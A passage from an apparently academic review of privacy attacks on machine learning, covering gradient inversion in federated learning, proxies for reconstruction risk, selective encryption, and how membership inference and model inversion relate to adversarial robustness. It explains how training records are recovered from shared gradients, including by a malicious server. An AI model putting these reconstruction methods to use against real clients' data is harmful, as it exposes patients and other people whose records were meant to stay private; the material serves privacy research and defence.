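Federated learning allows several parties, such as hospitals, to train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current weights to the parties, called clients. In the simplest version, each client computes the gradient of the loss on its own records with respect to the weights and returns only that gradient. The server averages the gradients and uses the result to update the weights. In federated averaging, each client takes several training steps on its own data and then returns the updated weights.

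Gradient inversion reconstructs training records from the updates that clients send to the server. Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but may analyse everything it receives.

### Recovering an input by division

A linear layer with a bias computes z = Wx + b. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output zᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

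Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns xⱼ exactly, provided that δᵢ isn't zero.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and δ for one output is −0.4. The weight gradient is then (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and the bias gradient is −0.4, so dividing the first by the second recovers the input. If the model fits the record much better and δ is only −0.0004, every entry is a thousand times smaller but the ratios are the same. The size of the gradient doesn't matter as long as the client sends enough digits. Gradient clipping doesn't prevent the recovery by itself, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor.

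Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that an attacker can work backwards in this way through a fully connected network. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, so division recovers only the features that enter the final layer. The final layer's bias gradient also reveals the label. With the cross-entropy loss, this gradient is pᵢ for each wrong class and pᵢ − 1 for the correct one, so the only negative entry identifies the correct class.

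When the gradient is averaged over several records, division returns only a weighted mixture of the inputs. But if a ReLU unit is active for only one record in the batch, its gradient still reveals that record. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which a malicious server alters the weights to make this happen. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients check the weights statistically before training, and argues that such attacks are then not a serious threat. The attack in *SPEAR++* (2025) uses dictionary learning, a method for separating sparse mixtures into their components, to overcome much of an earlier attack's difficulty with scale.

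### Gradient matching and the gradient norm

For other networks, the attacker searches for an input that would have produced the observed gradient g*:

minimize over x: D( g(x), g* ) + α · R(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient that a candidate image x would produce, the matching loss D measures the mismatch between the two gradients, and R penalizes unnatural images, such as those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker usually starts from random noise and adjusts the image over thousands of steps. The two common choices for D are the squared distance between the gradients and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them.

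The gradient norm became a proxy for vulnerability because a gradient close to zero seems to carry little information. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) provided some evidence for this in *See through Gradients*. They reconstructed ImageNet photographs from gradients averaged over batches of 48 images, and about 28% of the reconstructions resembled their own original more than any other image. The share nearly doubled for batches made up of the images with the largest gradient norm in each class. But such images are probably also unusual, which would make them easier to identify even from a poor reconstruction.

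Geiping and colleagues argued that the gradient's norm mainly reflects how well the model already fits a record, while its direction carries the information about the record's content, so they used the cosine distance. On a trained ResNet, their attack reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of image quality) of 14.0 decibels, compared with 6.9 for an earlier attack that used the squared distance and a different optimizer. They also recovered recognizable photographs from a trained ResNet-152, although the results varied widely between images.

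### A proxy that depends on the matching loss

Hong, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Foreseeing Reconstruction Quality of Gradient Inversion*, found that one image may be easier to reconstruct than another when gradients are matched by squared distance, but harder when they are matched by cosine distance. Each image's gradient norm is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the ranking changes.

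Their replacement is an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the matching loss with respect to the image, calculated at the true image x*. The matching loss and its gradient are both zero there, so for a small change d,

D(x* + d) ≈ ½ dᵀHd

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the weight gradient with respect to the input. For the squared distance, H is proportional to JᵀJ. For the cosine distance, it is

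H = Jᵀ( I − uuᵀ )J / ‖g*‖², where u = g*/‖g*‖

The term in brackets removes any change in the gradient's length, and the division removes its overall scale. In the linear-layer example with δ held fixed, the eigenvalues for the squared distance are proportional to δ², but those for the cosine distance don't depend on δ.

Hong and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset, one at a time, and kept the best of three attempts. They used four small networks for the low-resolution images and two larger ones for ImageNet. The table gives the average rank correlation between each proxy and the mean squared error of the reconstruction. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

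| Images | Matching loss | Gradient norm | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Squared distance | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared distance | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| ImageNette | Squared distance | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | Squared distance | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | −0.28 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cosine distance | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
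| ImageNette | Cosine distance | −0.13 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Cosine distance | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With the squared distance, the correlations for the gradient norm are all positive, whereas they would be negative if large gradients made images easier to recover. On ImageNet, the images with the largest gradients were clearly the hardest to reconstruct. Hong and colleagues suspect that the overall scale of the gradient affects both the norm and the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore add little to the norm in that row, and their advantage is much clearer for the cosine distance on small images.

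The results also depend on the measure of similarity. LPIPS compares images using the features of a trained network, which is closer to human judgement. With the squared distance, the correlation between LPIPS and the largest eigenvalue ranged from −0.15 to 0.49. A client also has to guess which matching loss the attacker will use. Combining an eigenvalue for each loss gave correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with the mean squared error in seven of eight tests on low-resolution images. The correlation was weak in the eighth test, which used CIFAR-10 and the cosine distance.

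Hong and colleagues expect large eigenvalues to make an image safer because they make the optimization harder. They prove that a suitable gradient step lowers the squared distance by at least ‖∇D‖²/(4L²), where L bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the image, and infer that progress is slower when L is large. However, ∇D is proportional to J. Multiplying J by ten multiplies both ‖∇D‖² and L² by 100, so the guaranteed drop is unchanged for the same mismatch between gradients. The support for the proxy therefore comes from the measured correlations.

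*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about J, that protection is greatest when some changes to the image barely affect the gradient. The two views apply to different situations. If a client adds noise to its gradient, even a perfect optimizer can't detect a change whose effect is smaller than the noise. Hong and colleagues consider gradients without noise, where the difficulty is finding the right image. A small eigenvalue can therefore indicate safety when the client adds noise and danger when it doesn't.

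### Choosing which parameters to encrypt

Sensitivity measures can also help a client decide which parts of an update to hide. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without reading them, but it commonly multiplies computation and communication by about 15. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, reduce this by encrypting only the most sensitive parameters. For each weight wₘ, a client with K records calculates

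Sₘ = (1/K) · Σₖ | ∂/∂yₖ ( ∂L/∂wₘ ) |

A weight's sensitivity is the average change in its gradient when the true label yₖ changes slightly. The server combines the clients' encrypted sensitivity maps, and the clients then encrypt the most sensitive share of parameters in every round.

On LeNet, a small image classifier, encrypting the top 10% of parameters stopped an early gradient-matching attack, while stopping it with randomly chosen parameters required encrypting 42.5%. On the language model BERT, encrypting the top 30% protected the text better than encrypting a random 75%. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the top 30% along with the first and last layers.

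They also offer an argument based on differential privacy, which requires adding noise to all the unencrypted values. If sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, encrypting the most sensitive share p of the values multiplies the privacy parameter ε by (1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for a random share. With p = 10%, these factors are 0.81 and 0.90, too close to explain the large difference in the experiments. The argument also defines sensitivity differently, as how much one person's data can change a value.

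The linear layer shows how a sensitivity map can fail. With one output and the loss ½(z − y)², δ equals z − y, so each weight has sensitivity |xⱼ| and the bias has sensitivity 1. For the input (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), encrypting the most sensitive quarter of the four parameters hides only the bias gradient. The attacker can no longer divide by it, but can still recover the picture except for its overall scale and sign, because the weight gradient is proportional to the input.

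Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on FedML-HE, made a broader comparison in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. They ranked parameters by sensitivity, gradient magnitude and weight magnitude. They define sensitivity as a derivative with respect to the input, although the original formula uses the label, as *SenseCrypt* (2025) also notes. The table gives the smallest share of parameters that had to be encrypted to reach a chosen level of protection. The text comes from CoLA, a collection of short English sentences.

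| Attack and model | Sensitivity | Gradient magnitude | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, LeNet | 30% | 20% | not reached |
| Inverting Gradients, larger convolutional network | 30% | 20% | not reached |
| LAMP, BERT | not reached | 40% | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | not reached | 10% | not reached |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

Gradient magnitude was the most consistent choice, although the tests used only five or ten texts per dataset and ten images. LAMP reconstructs text by gradient matching. DAGER instead solves for the text from a small part of the gradient in the attention layers, so hiding a few of those entries stops it.

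This method ranks the entries within a single gradient by magnitude, whereas the gradient norm compares records, so the method's success doesn't show that the norm is a good proxy after all. Large entries contribute most to either matching loss, so hiding them removes much of what the attacker tries to match.

Gu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the reconstruction error, but they assume the attacker's reconstruction gives random values for the encrypted entries. An attacker who recovered the true record from the visible entries would also match the encrypted ones, so the limit would be zero. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes the evidence for selective encryption as almost entirely empirical.

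Gradient magnitudes need no extra computation, because clients calculate the gradients anyway. By contrast, Gu and colleagues needed 81 seconds to calculate the sensitivities for LeNet and about 31 minutes for the larger convolutional network. Even approximating them for GPT-2 took about 45 minutes. In tests reported in *SenseCrypt*, the original FedML-HE method took more than four hours for 50,000 parameters on a processor running five threads.

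### How realistic the attacks are

Estimates of this risk affect real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project.

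Du and colleagues found that the attacks quickly weaken under ordinary training conditions. On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance between the original image and its reconstruction rose from 0.02 after one local update to 0.15 after four and 0.25 after eight. They regard reconstructions above 0.1 as unrecognizable. Gu and colleagues required at least 0.3 for adequate protection, so the number of updates needed to protect a client depends partly on the threshold.

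Du and colleagues also attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. Their proxy is the inverse of the average size of J near the true image, with more weight on the early layers. It was high while the attacks worked and low once they failed. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that high sensitivity makes reconstruction harder, but Du and colleagues only compare the curves and don't report a correlation.

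Simple changes to the gradient were often an effective defence. Rounding each entry to two bits protected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping, however, had almost no effect on the attacks even when it considerably reduced accuracy, as expected if the gradient's direction carries most of the information.

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages, including known labels and one image per update. Among five modern ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T allowed even a partial reconstruction, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost to noise. Small design choices had large effects. In one comparison, they recovered images from a ResNet-18 that normalized before each convolution but not from one that normalized afterwards.

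They also question whether a measurement at the true image can predict an attack that starts from noise. Their probe follows a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each tested point, it compares a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length and checks whether any of the random steps lowers the matching loss more. This takes about 4,000 gradient computations, far fewer than a full attack.

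For the object detector RetinaNet, a random move did better than a step towards the image at 68% of the points. Steps towards the image were consistently better only over roughly the last 30% of the path, so a measurement at the true image would have missed the obstacle. For another detector, YOLOv8-nano, no random move beat a step towards the image, and the attack recovered a faint picture when the client's normalization layers used stored averages, which is unusual during training. The matching loss varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the path, and the attack failed in 32-bit arithmetic but worked in double precision, much like gradient masking.

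The probe can rule out an attack more reliably than it can predict one. The ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10 resisted reconstruction, although random moves won at only 9% and 1% of the points, respectively. On full-size ImageNet images, the random moves were too weak to win for any model, so the probe couldn't separate vulnerable models from resistant ones.

These negative results cover images and an honest server that has no generative model of the clients' data. Valadi and colleagues tested only one image per setting, and they excluded common medical-imaging setups because these resemble the designs they found vulnerable. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks now extend to large batches, language models and leakage over several rounds.

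## Whether adversarial and privacy risk rise together

In each of the eight pairs of models that Liu and colleagues compared, the model trained on fewer images was easier to fool and leaked more information about its training data. If one sensitivity number could measure both risks, a change to training that lowers one risk should also lower the other. Several training methods target only one risk, so this can be tested. Adversarial training usually makes a model harder to fool but increases leakage. The effect of differentially private training on robustness is less clear.

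### Adversarial training and membership leakage

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on models trained with six defences against adversarial examples. Their first attack classifies an image as part of the training set if the model gives its correct label a high enough probability. The second does the same after altering the image with PGD. The table gives results for three of the defences on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the original and altered images. The last column gives the accuracy of the better attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

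| Training | Test accuracy | Under PGD, training images | Under PGD, test images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

All three defences made the model more robust but also made it leak more about its training data. Song and colleagues give two reasons. Adversarial training keeps the loss low in a small region around each training image, but much of this robustness doesn't carry over to new images. Fitting a whole region around each image also gives that image more influence on the model. To check the second reason, they retrained the models six times, leaving out ten images each time. Leaving out an image changed the adversarially trained model's confidence in that image's label more than it changed the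 ordinary model's.

The difference in robustness between training and test images is enough to explain most of the leakage after PGD training. The model withstands PGD on 96.1% of training images and 46.6% of test images, so an attacker who guesses that every image on which it does so was in the training set would be right ½(1 + 0.961 − 0.466), or 74.7% of the time. Evasion and privacy risk can change separately because an evasion attack depends on how the model performs on new inputs, whereas membership inference depends on the difference between its behavior on training records and on new ones. TRADES was as robust as PGD training on test images but less robust on training images, and it leaked less.

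Stronger adversarial training generally increased leakage. The better attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% with a training limit of 2/255 to 72.4% with 4/255 and 75.7% with 8/255. Using adversarial examples for half the training images reduced the attack's accuracy to 67.2%, while the model's accuracy under PGD fell only from 46.6% to 43.2%.

Lower accuracy on ordinary test images can't fully explain the increase in privacy risk. Song and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with a defence that minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss under adversarial perturbation. When they defended against perturbations of up to 0.25/255, test accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.1%, but the accuracy of the membership inference attack also rose, from 71.5% to 76.2%.

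There were exceptions on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. A model trained with another provable defence kept 78.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.1% for the ordinary model, and the best membership attack was right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1%. The defended model's test accuracy was about six percentage points lower, and Song and colleagues point out that it fitted even its training images poorly, with accuracy below 90%. A model can therefore be both more robust and more private than an ordinary one, at least if it is less accurate. Song and colleagues leave open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict.

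These attacks are weak by current standards, and their average accuracy is a poor guide to how often they can confidently identify training examples. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) used LiRA with 128 reference models on adversarially trained ResNet-50s. It also tested a penalty on the variance of losses within each batch, which discourages large differences in loss between hard and easy examples. The table gives accuracy under adversarial attack and LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

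| Training | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, LiRA | CIFAR-100, under attack | CIFAR-100, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 36.0% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 67.2% |
| PGD examples with penalty | 35.0% | 12.4% | 15.6% | 64.7% |
| TRADES | 44.4% | 12.1% | 18.9% | 52.6% |
| TRADES with penalty | 42.9% | 8.5% | 16.8% | 47.8% |

For comparison, LiRA identified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 members and 27.0% of CIFAR-100 members in Kim and colleagues' ordinary models. Luo and Li's rates are higher, which agrees with the earlier finding, but the architectures and training sets differ, and Luo and Li don't report an ordinary model. Their results are better evidence for comparing kinds of adversarial training. TRADES was more robust than PGD training on both datasets and also leaked less, so more robustness doesn't always mean more leakage. The penalty reduced leakage considerably on CIFAR-10 and lowered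 robustness slightly, but it helped much less on CIFAR-100.

Overfitting probably causes much of the conflict. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) attributes the leakage of adversarially trained models to overfitting, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA loses much of its advantage when developers use standard methods to prevent it. Stopping adversarial training early made the models of Stutz and colleagues more robust, and might therefore reduce both risks.

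### Private training and robustness

Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients, and some of it remains in the weights, where an attacker may be able to exploit it. Suppose every weight of the earlier 3,072-input classifier receives independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, equal to the size of the weights. The noise averages zero, so the expected margin stays the same, but the average size of a weight rises by 17%. An attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 then moves the margin by about 2.25 instead of 1.93.

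Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse this effect in a small ReLU network with two classes. Each input has two patches, one with a feature that identifies the class and one with random noise. They assume that the features are much larger than both the patch noise and the privacy noise, that each batch contains a fixed share of the dataset, and that the learning rate is small. They also assume that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant. With high probability, the adversarial loss is then at most the limit they derive for the ordinary loss plus a term of order

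[ TC/m + √(Td)·σ/m + √d·σ₀ ] · ζ · d^(1−1/p)

Here T is the number of training steps, C the clipping length, m the number of filters per class, d the size of a patch, σ the standard deviation of the privacy noise, σ₀ that of the initial weights, and ζ the attacker's limit in the ℓp norm. If σ is fixed, the noise term grows with √T. But keeping the same overall privacy guarantee over more steps requires σ to grow with √T too, which makes the term grow in proportion to T.

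A higher upper limit doesn't prove that the loss itself is higher, and the first term would grow with T even without noise. Xu and Chen also derive a lower limit on the expected ordinary loss, and this limit rises with the privacy noise. It also applies to the loss under attack, which can't be lower than the ordinary loss. However, it shows only that noise makes the network a worse classifier, not that the network becomes more sensitive to small input changes.

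Their experiments are also limited. On artificial data, more noise raised the loss under PGD for some classes and groups. On real images, they kept the privacy level at ε = 3 and added padding to make the objects smaller. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, MNIST accuracy under PGD fell from 95% without padding to 1% when padding made up 75% of the image. This shows that smaller objects are easier to attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. The private CIFAR-10 model had 3% accuracy under attack, but an ordinary network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested at the same limit had 0.2%.

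In a more direct comparison by Luo and Li, adding clipping and noise to PGD training on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy under attack from 36.0% to 23.9%, but ordinary accuracy fell even more, from 81.3% to 38.6%. The private model therefore withstood the attack on about 62% of the images it could classify, compared with 44% for the non-private model. Most of the drop in accuracy under attack came from classifying fewer images correctly even without an attack. The images the private model could still classify may also have been easier, so the higher share doesn't prove that privacy training helped. The noise had a standard deviation of only 5% of the clipping length, so the formal privacy guarantee would have been weak.

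Other results are mixed. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) cite two studies in which aspects of private training made models easier to fool, and one by Zhang and Bu showing that private models can also be robust. Xu and Chen mention a theoretical analysis in which privacy noise improves generalization in two-layer networks when the data have very many dimensions. Ravikumar and colleagues' theorem relates privacy to input curvature, but it is too loose to show whether adversarial and privacy risk rise together.

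### Defences against image reconstruction

Torp and colleagues studied model inversion, a different privacy attack from membership inference. The attacker has the weights of a face-recognition model and an image generator trained on other people's faces. To reconstruct a particular person's face, the attacker adjusts the generator's input until the model confidently identifies the generated face as that person. The privacy score is the share of these faces that a separate classifier also identifies as the target, so it measures whether the model reveals what someone looks like.

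Membership inference and model inversion can give opposite results. Torp and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on faces with randomly shuffled labels. It learned 99.6% of the training labels but predicted only 0.1% of the test labels correctly. An attacker who guessed that every image the model labelled correctly was in the training set would therefore be right more than 99% of the time, but model inversion failed. In another experiment, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in every image before training on it. Model inversion still succeeded for 59% of its reconstructions, compared with 63% for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

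They then used AutoAttack to measure how robust models trained with several model inversion defences were to adversarial examples. With the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to the images, almost every model had 0% accuracy, so they used much smaller limits. The table gives results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. MID and BiDO penalize statistical dependence between the images and the model's internal features, and TL-DMI leaves the early layers of a pretrained model unchanged.

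| Defence | Test accuracy | Successful reconstructions | Under attack, 0.13/255 | Under attack, 0.64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |

Models whose defences reduced leakage were usually also easier to fool. Across 18 models trained on FaceScrub or CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, a regression on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under three attack sizes explained about 93% of the variance in successful reconstructions (adjusted R² = 0.934). However, the regression used four predictors for only 18 models. Accuracy under attacks of size 0.13/255 alone gave an R² of 0.743, and with a different reconstruction attack, the full regression's R² fell to 0.628. The pattern also had exceptions. On CelebA, for example, the MID defence reduced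 reconstruction, but accuracy under attacks of size 0.64/255 was higher with MID than without any defence.

Torp and colleagues attribute the pattern to non-robust features, which help predict the label but are invisible to people and can be reversed by tiny changes to the image. A model that relies on them can recognize a person without containing much information about what the person looks like. To test this explanation, they designed a training method roughly opposite to adversarial training. It finds a tiny change that makes the model mistake one person for another, then trains the model to label the altered photograph as the second person. The loss also rewards correct labels on unaltered photographs.

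They trained ten ResNet-152s on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to receive this treatment. The treatment reduced successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. In the main experiments, a model trained this way had 93.9% test accuracy, which fell to 11.9% under attack with changes of 0.00001 (about 0.003/255). The random assignment shows that the treatment caused the drop in reconstruction. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the treatment may also have made the model's gradients less useful to the attacker.

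A later study by the same researchers, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), applied the published regression to other defences and training methods, and its pseudo-R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. Some defences appeared to protect privacy without making the model less robust, and adversarially trained models leaked much less than the regression predicted. But changing the attack's loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold often increased leakage considerably. Successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS, a defence that makes the model overconfident, and from 15.1% to 45.9% for TL-DMI. The original attack had failed for much the same reason as PGD does under gradient masking.

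The result also depended on the classifier used to evaluate the reconstructed faces. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90.1% of them. With the stronger attacks and this second classifier, the pseudo-R² rose to 0.740. Some of the improvement may come from the classifier more readily recognizing images based on the same robust features it uses. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as the correct standard.

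### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to records

Let θ(D) be the weights that result from training on a dataset D. The two sensitivities for a record z, with input x and label y, are

input sensitivity: ‖∇ₓL(θ(D), x, y)‖

record sensitivity: L(θ(D without z), x, y) − L(θ(D), x, y)

Adversarial risk depends on how a model with fixed weights responds to changes in its input, while privacy risk depends on how the models from two training runs differ on the same input. These definitions do not imply that the two risks rise or fall together.

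In linear regression, a model can be sensitive to its inputs without being sensitive to any one record, or the reverse, because the slope determines how far a small input change moves the prediction but has no effect on leverage. In the earlier example with inputs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the last record has a leverage of 0.9, so the model is very sensitive to that record. But if the slope is 0.1, an attacker who changes an input by 0.5 moves the prediction by only 0.05. If 1,000 records all have an input of 1 and the slope is 10, the same attack moves the prediction by 5, but each record has a leverage of only 0.001.

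A classifier can also have a high risk of one kind and a low risk of the other. If a developer sets the weights of the 3,072-input classifier without using any training data, no membership attack can do better than guessing, but changing each pixel by 8/255 still flips the label. A second classifier might store every training image, give its label to any input within a certain distance, and give a default label to everything else. If the stored images are far enough apart, no change smaller than that distance can alter a training image's label. But removing an image whose label isn't the default changes the prediction for it from right to wrong, so its memorization score is 1. Adversarial training makes a network somewhat more like this second classifier when the network fits a region around each training image without becoming robust around new ones.

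The two sensitivities can still rise together when they have a common cause, as probably happened in Liu and colleagues' pairs. Training a deep network on fewer images makes it depend more on each one. It also changes what the network learns about the classes, which can make the network easier to fool.
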